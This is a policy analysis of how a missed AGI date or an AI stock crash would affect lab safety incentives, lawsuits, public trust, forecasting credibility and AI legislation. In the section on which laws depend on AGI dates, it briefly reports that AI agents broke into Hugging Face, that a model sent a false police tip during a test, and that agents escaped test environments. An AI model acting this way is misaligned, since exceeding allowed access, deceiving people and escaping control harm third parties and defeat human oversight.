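Shareholder lawsuits are another restraint. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's listing can sue if the prospectus contained a serious misstatement, and they do not have to prove that it was deliberate. Damages depend largely on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. If the shares were at $60 when investors sued, the loss would be $23 a share, or roughly $26 billion across about 1.13 billion shares. Anthropic could reduce that sum by showing that something else, such as a general fall in AI shares, caused the drop.

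Directors can also be liable for ignoring a danger central to the business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders argued that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million in 2021. Directors of AI companies therefore have a personal reason to request and read safety reports. That incentive is limited, because the Boeing case came only after the deaths and insurers paid the settlement.

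The threat of lawsuits can also make companies promise less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because a lab that writes a vague framework is unlikely to break it.

### What would show which effect is stronger

| Evidence | Strain weakens safety | Strain restrains the lab |
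|---|---|---|
| Changes to safety frameworks | The lab loosens its rules soon after missing revenue targets | The rules hold while revenue falls |
| Finished models | The lab releases one although its testers want more time | The lab holds one back while short of cash |
| OpenAI's safety committee | It lets a contested release proceed to protect revenue | It stops or delays a release |
| Amended loan contracts | Lenders demand more revenue or cuts in testing | Lenders limit spending on new training runs |
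| Shareholder lawsuits | Investors object to the cost of safety | Investors challenge false claims about safety |

Much of this evidence is not public. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding when it published the contract. OpenAI, still a private company, discloses less, though a prospectus for a listing in 2027 would have to describe its main debts and their conditions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can already ask how OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers, since they receive regular reports from the company's directors and managers. California's response to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would show whether a lab that breaks its own framework faces any consequences.

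## What missed predictions would do to public trust and AI policy

Politicians decide how strict the rules for a struggling lab will be, and they pay attention to voters. A missed AGI date could change what voters think of AI products, AI companies, or the people who warn that AI is dangerous. Americans' opinions of these three are quite different, and pollsters ask about each in a different way.

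### What Americans trust and believe

Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and NORC (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026) asked about AI-produced information. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses that use AI, and YouGov asked about AI as a threat to humanity. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the pace of AI development.

| Subject | Question | Answers | Poll |
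|---|---|---|---|
| Products | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | 21% most or almost all of the time, 76% some of the time or hardly ever | Quinnipiac University, March 2026, 1,397 adults |
| Products | How much do you trust the information provided by AI? | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all | NORC, November 2025, 1,090 adults |
| Companies | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 | Gallup, 2026 |
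| Warnings | Are you concerned that AI could threaten humanity? | 77% concerned, including 39% very concerned | YouGov, December 2025, 1,287 adults |
| Warnings | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults |

Differences in wording explain much of the gap between the two polls on products. Someone who checks every chatbot answer could say that AI is trustworthy "only some of the time" in one poll and report "some trust" in the other. To measure how a missed AGI date affects trust, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after that date.

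People who use AI products more tend to trust them more. In NORC's poll, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust, compared with 20% of people who had never used AI. Using AI may build trust, or people who distrust it may avoid using it. Either way, a missed AGI date should have little effect on trust in products, because a chatbot that gave good answers before the date will still give them afterward. A crash could damage trust more if labs gave customers worse models to save money.

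Americans already think poorly of AI companies. Gallup found that trust among adults under 30 fell from 30% to 20% in a year, though its question covers all businesses that use AI, not just the labs. But few people know the executives who made the promises. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 65% of respondents were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei. People who have never heard of these executives cannot feel let down by them if their forecasts fail. Elon Musk is far better known, and 56% view him unfavourably, but people have many reasons to dislike him besides his AI predictions.

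Many people who distrust the companies still believe the warnings. Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reads a Politico poll from the same month as evidence that most Americans accept what AI leaders say about the danger. But respondents worry more about people misusing AI. In Navigator Research's October poll, 75% were concerned about uses such as cyberattacks, which do not depend on AGI.

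The poll question most relevant to a missed timeline is whether AI has developed more slowly than people expected. In March, 51% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that it was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was slower. In February, a majority told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI. So the public is mostly not waiting for AGI, and a crash would confirm many people's existing doubts about the spending.

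Opinion can also shift for no obvious reason. Navigator Research found that 42% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, but 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October. A single poll taken after a missed date would therefore prove little about its effect. American polls also don't apply everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently more optimistic than people in North America and Europe.

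### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and all but one of the votes went against data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which excludes large AI sites, and five others banned data centres altogether. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

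Measures usually reach the ballot only where people are already angry, so these places are not a random sample. But polls show similar opposition elsewhere. In March, 65% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 24% supported one. In October, 71% of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

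Data centres also featured in state-wide races. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium. Candidates win for many reasons, so these races are weaker evidence than the ballot measures.

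Voters' reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with AGI. Of those who opposed a local data centre in Quinnipiac University's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had campaigned on these problems for years. A missed date for AGI would not make electricity cheaper. A crash might reduce the opposition by stopping construction, or increase it if households had to pay for power lines that nobody used.

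The result also complicates Leicht's fear that a crash would make anti-AI populism attractive. Candidates were already winning on the issue two days before the worst day of the sell-off, while AI was improving quickly.

### Public trust as a financial risk

A loss of public trust could itself reduce the value of AI assets until companies and authorities dealt with its causes, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech published on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. He said an AI boom could also go wrong, even if the technology is useful, if investors overestimate the returns, expect them too soon, or price competing companies as if all of them could win.

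The local votes show one way this could happen. Suppose opponents keep a finished $10 billion data centre from opening for a year. If 60% of the money went on chips that last five years, the chips lose $1.2 billion of their value without earning anything. Investors who require an 8% return forgo another $0.8 billion. The delay costs $2 billion even if the chips work and demand is strong.

Bailey remained optimistic about AI's effect on growth and did not say that AI was in a bubble. He proposed more testing of models before and after release, better reporting and investigation of incidents, and reliable ways for people to intervene. He argued that these measures serve both the public and companies' commercial interests. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but a lab short of cash may gain more from releasing a model early than it loses from a small fall in trust that its rivals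 share.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Many people who warn about AI fear that a missed date will discredit them. Tornado warnings are the best test of that fear, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences such as the storm's strength. When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They inferred from the casualties that people in these areas were slower to take shelter, but did not observe how people responded to warnings.

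*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) drew on a survey of residents. They disagreed about what counts as a false alarm, and the false alarm rate they perceived was not clearly related to the actual rate in their county. Even so, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. This supports Simmons and Sutter, but it is hard to say how a false alarm rate that people misjudge could affect their behaviour.

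A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. The respondents reported their own behaviour, however, and may have overstated how often they took shelter.

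In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. If they did nothing and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. People who got advice with more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

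On this evidence, false alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings somewhat but do not eliminate it. The comparison with AI is loose, because a tornado warning expires within an hour and people hear many of them, whereas an AGI forecast covers years. Many AGI dates were also promises to investors, and a late product is a different failure from a disaster that did not happen. A cry-wolf effect is more likely among officials than among voters, since Leicht points out that policymakers keep the memos in which experts told them how fast AI would move, and most voters never saw those memos.

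### Prevention that looks like a false alarm

A correct warning can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs. When 1 January 2000 passed without major disruption, many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

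The Y2K bug did cause some unrepaired or badly repaired systems to fail. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. These failures show that the bug was real, but not that it would have brought down power grids or banks.

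The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that American companies had already fixed. Quiggin's comparison does not settle the dispute, but it is the right kind of test, because the lack of major failures on the night is by itself very little evidence of whether the repairs were needed.

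After repairs, a quiet night is only weak evidence that the danger was trivial. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks the danger was equally likely to be serious or trivial. A trivial danger is certain to leave the night quiet, while a serious one has a 90% chance of doing so with repairs and a 10% chance without them. A quiet night after repairs lowers the probability that the danger was serious only from 50% to 47%. Without repairs, it would fall to 9%.

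If a lab withholds a dangerous model and no disaster follows, critics will likewise say that the lab exaggerated the danger, perhaps to attract attention. Engineers who repaired old programs could at least show the faulty code. AI companies could similarly publish their testers' findings and the changes they made, leaving out details that would help attackers, and let outsiders check them.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critic

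A missed date may also affect the people who believed in it. The classic account is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the most committed members became more eager to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Persuading others makes the failed belief seem more reasonable to the believer.

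Critics of AI forecasters sometimes cite *When Prophecy Fails* to predict that the forecasters will only grow more certain when their dates pass. But the historical researcher Thomas Kelly rejected the book's central claims in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed archival papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also influenced the group by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their account was false.

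Kelly's critique removes a famous example, but it does not prove that believers always give up when a prophecy fails. *Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) describes a Christian group whose members spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Most kept their faith afterward but did not try to convert anyone. Small religious groups are a poor guide to AI researchers, who have jobs, critics and a steady supply of new evidence. We can judge forecasters' honesty better by how they revise their estimates than by any theory about failed prophets.

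### How to judge a forecast after its date

If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, that will not prove wrong a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance, because they already thought a miss was more likely. The miss would still be evidence about which forecasters have better models. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 60% chance by that date and another gave it 10%, so that they gave a miss a 40% and a 90% chance respectively. After a miss, an observer who had trusted them equally should think it about 69% likely, or 90 / (90 + 40), that the second had the better model.

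A forecaster's accuracy is much easier to judge from several forecasts than from one. If a forecaster correctly gives each of five unrelated events a 60% chance, the chance that none happens is about 1%. If the correct estimate is 10% for each event, that chance is 59%.

Brier scores can be used to keep a running record of a forecaster's accuracy. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and one of 30% scores 0.09. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's score worse on average. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% to attract attention can expect 0.30.

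A forecaster must also revise an estimate as the deadline approaches. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2030, or 50% in all. If 2026 passes without AGI and nothing else has changed, the chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 40 out of 90, or 44%. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the chance is 29%. Someone who still says 50% then may be right, but has to name the new evidence that justifies it. It is fair to ask for such evidence from anyone who gives the same date year after year, or who moves it back by a year every year.

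All of these methods fail when a forecast is loosely worded. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by mid-September. When the date came, he said this was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then that it was true of many teams but not all. He had not specified whose code he meant. Philip Tetlock, who collected some 28,000 predictions from experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that people who had been wrong often claimed they had nearly been right or had only got the timing wrong. A forecast is much easier to check if it includes a date, a probability, a test and a judge who has no stake in the result.

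### Which laws depend on AGI dates

If lawmakers stopped believing in AGI, some AI policies would lose their purpose. Others are based on what existing models have done. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. During a test that year, an Anthropic model also sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department able to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

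| Measure | Main provision | Would it make sense without AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if current models can do serious harm |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model is released | Yes, though the case is weaker if models stop improving |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside labs, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes, because such actions have already happened |
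| The same draft | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Only if progress is fast |
| EU AI Act | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with listed precursor traits | Mostly no |

The EU's AI law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, regardless of predictions about AGI. The European Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because their agents escaped from test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026). Some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of research. The investigations would test that argument, and a fall in AI share prices would not change the facts of the escapes.

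A missed date would therefore mainly weaken the superintelligence ban and the limits on growth. Slow progress would make a growth limit unnecessary but not harmful, since a slowly improving lab would stay below it. The greater danger for the other bills is that legislators would not read them closely enough to see how they differ from these two. Leicht wrote in 2025 that safety policy had no political home, because the right disliked regulation and the left doubted that AI was advancing quickly. The claim about the left now looks out of date, since 76% of Democrats in Labow's poll thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

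### Whether a crash would bring new rules or looser ones

Financial disasters often lead to new laws, as the campaigners who hope for a crash believe. The United States passed the Securities Act in May 1933, 43 months after the crash of 1929, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 28 months after the dot-com peak of March 2000, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. All three laws dealt with finance. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, tightened company accounting after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom but did not restrict the internet. By this precedent, an AI crash would produce rules about circular financing and hidden guarantees sooner than rules about dangerous models.

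Laws also take time to work. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If a crash came in January 2027 and Congress acted as quickly as it did after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the measures would take effect around May 2030, after many of the promised dates for AGI.

A recession could also push AI down the list of voters' concerns. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010) that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Concern about distant dangers from AI might fade in the same way, though concern about AI taking jobs would probably grow.

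Governments under pressure often relax rules while companies are in danger, and the same crisis can lead to stricter rules once the companies are safe. In the early 1980s, American regulators let failing savings and loan associations operate with less capital, and Congress let them make riskier investments. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion (Curry and Shibut, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, 2000). In April 2009, under pressure from Congress, the body that sets American accounting rules gave banks more freedom in valuing assets that had few buyers. Fifteen months later, the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial regulation.

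Governments have also relaxed AI rules without a crash. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Navigator Research reports that President Trump told technology executives at a summit before the midterms that AI companies should "self-regulate". Bailey sees similar pressure to loosen financial rules and attributes it partly to fading memories of the last crisis.

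Voters want the opposite. In Quinnipiac University polls, 74% said in March that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 86% in September supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But this demand existed before any crash and had not produced a federal law. One reason may be that voters don't clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

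The political response would probably depend on what caused the crash. If investors lost money because data centres were overbuilt, a government worried about jobs would have reason to speed up permits and ease conditions on the labs. If the crash followed a serious accident with an AI system, or fraud at a large AI company, the same government would find looser rules much harder to defend. A financing downturn is the worse case for safety, because regulators might relax their demands just when the labs were most tempted to cut corners.
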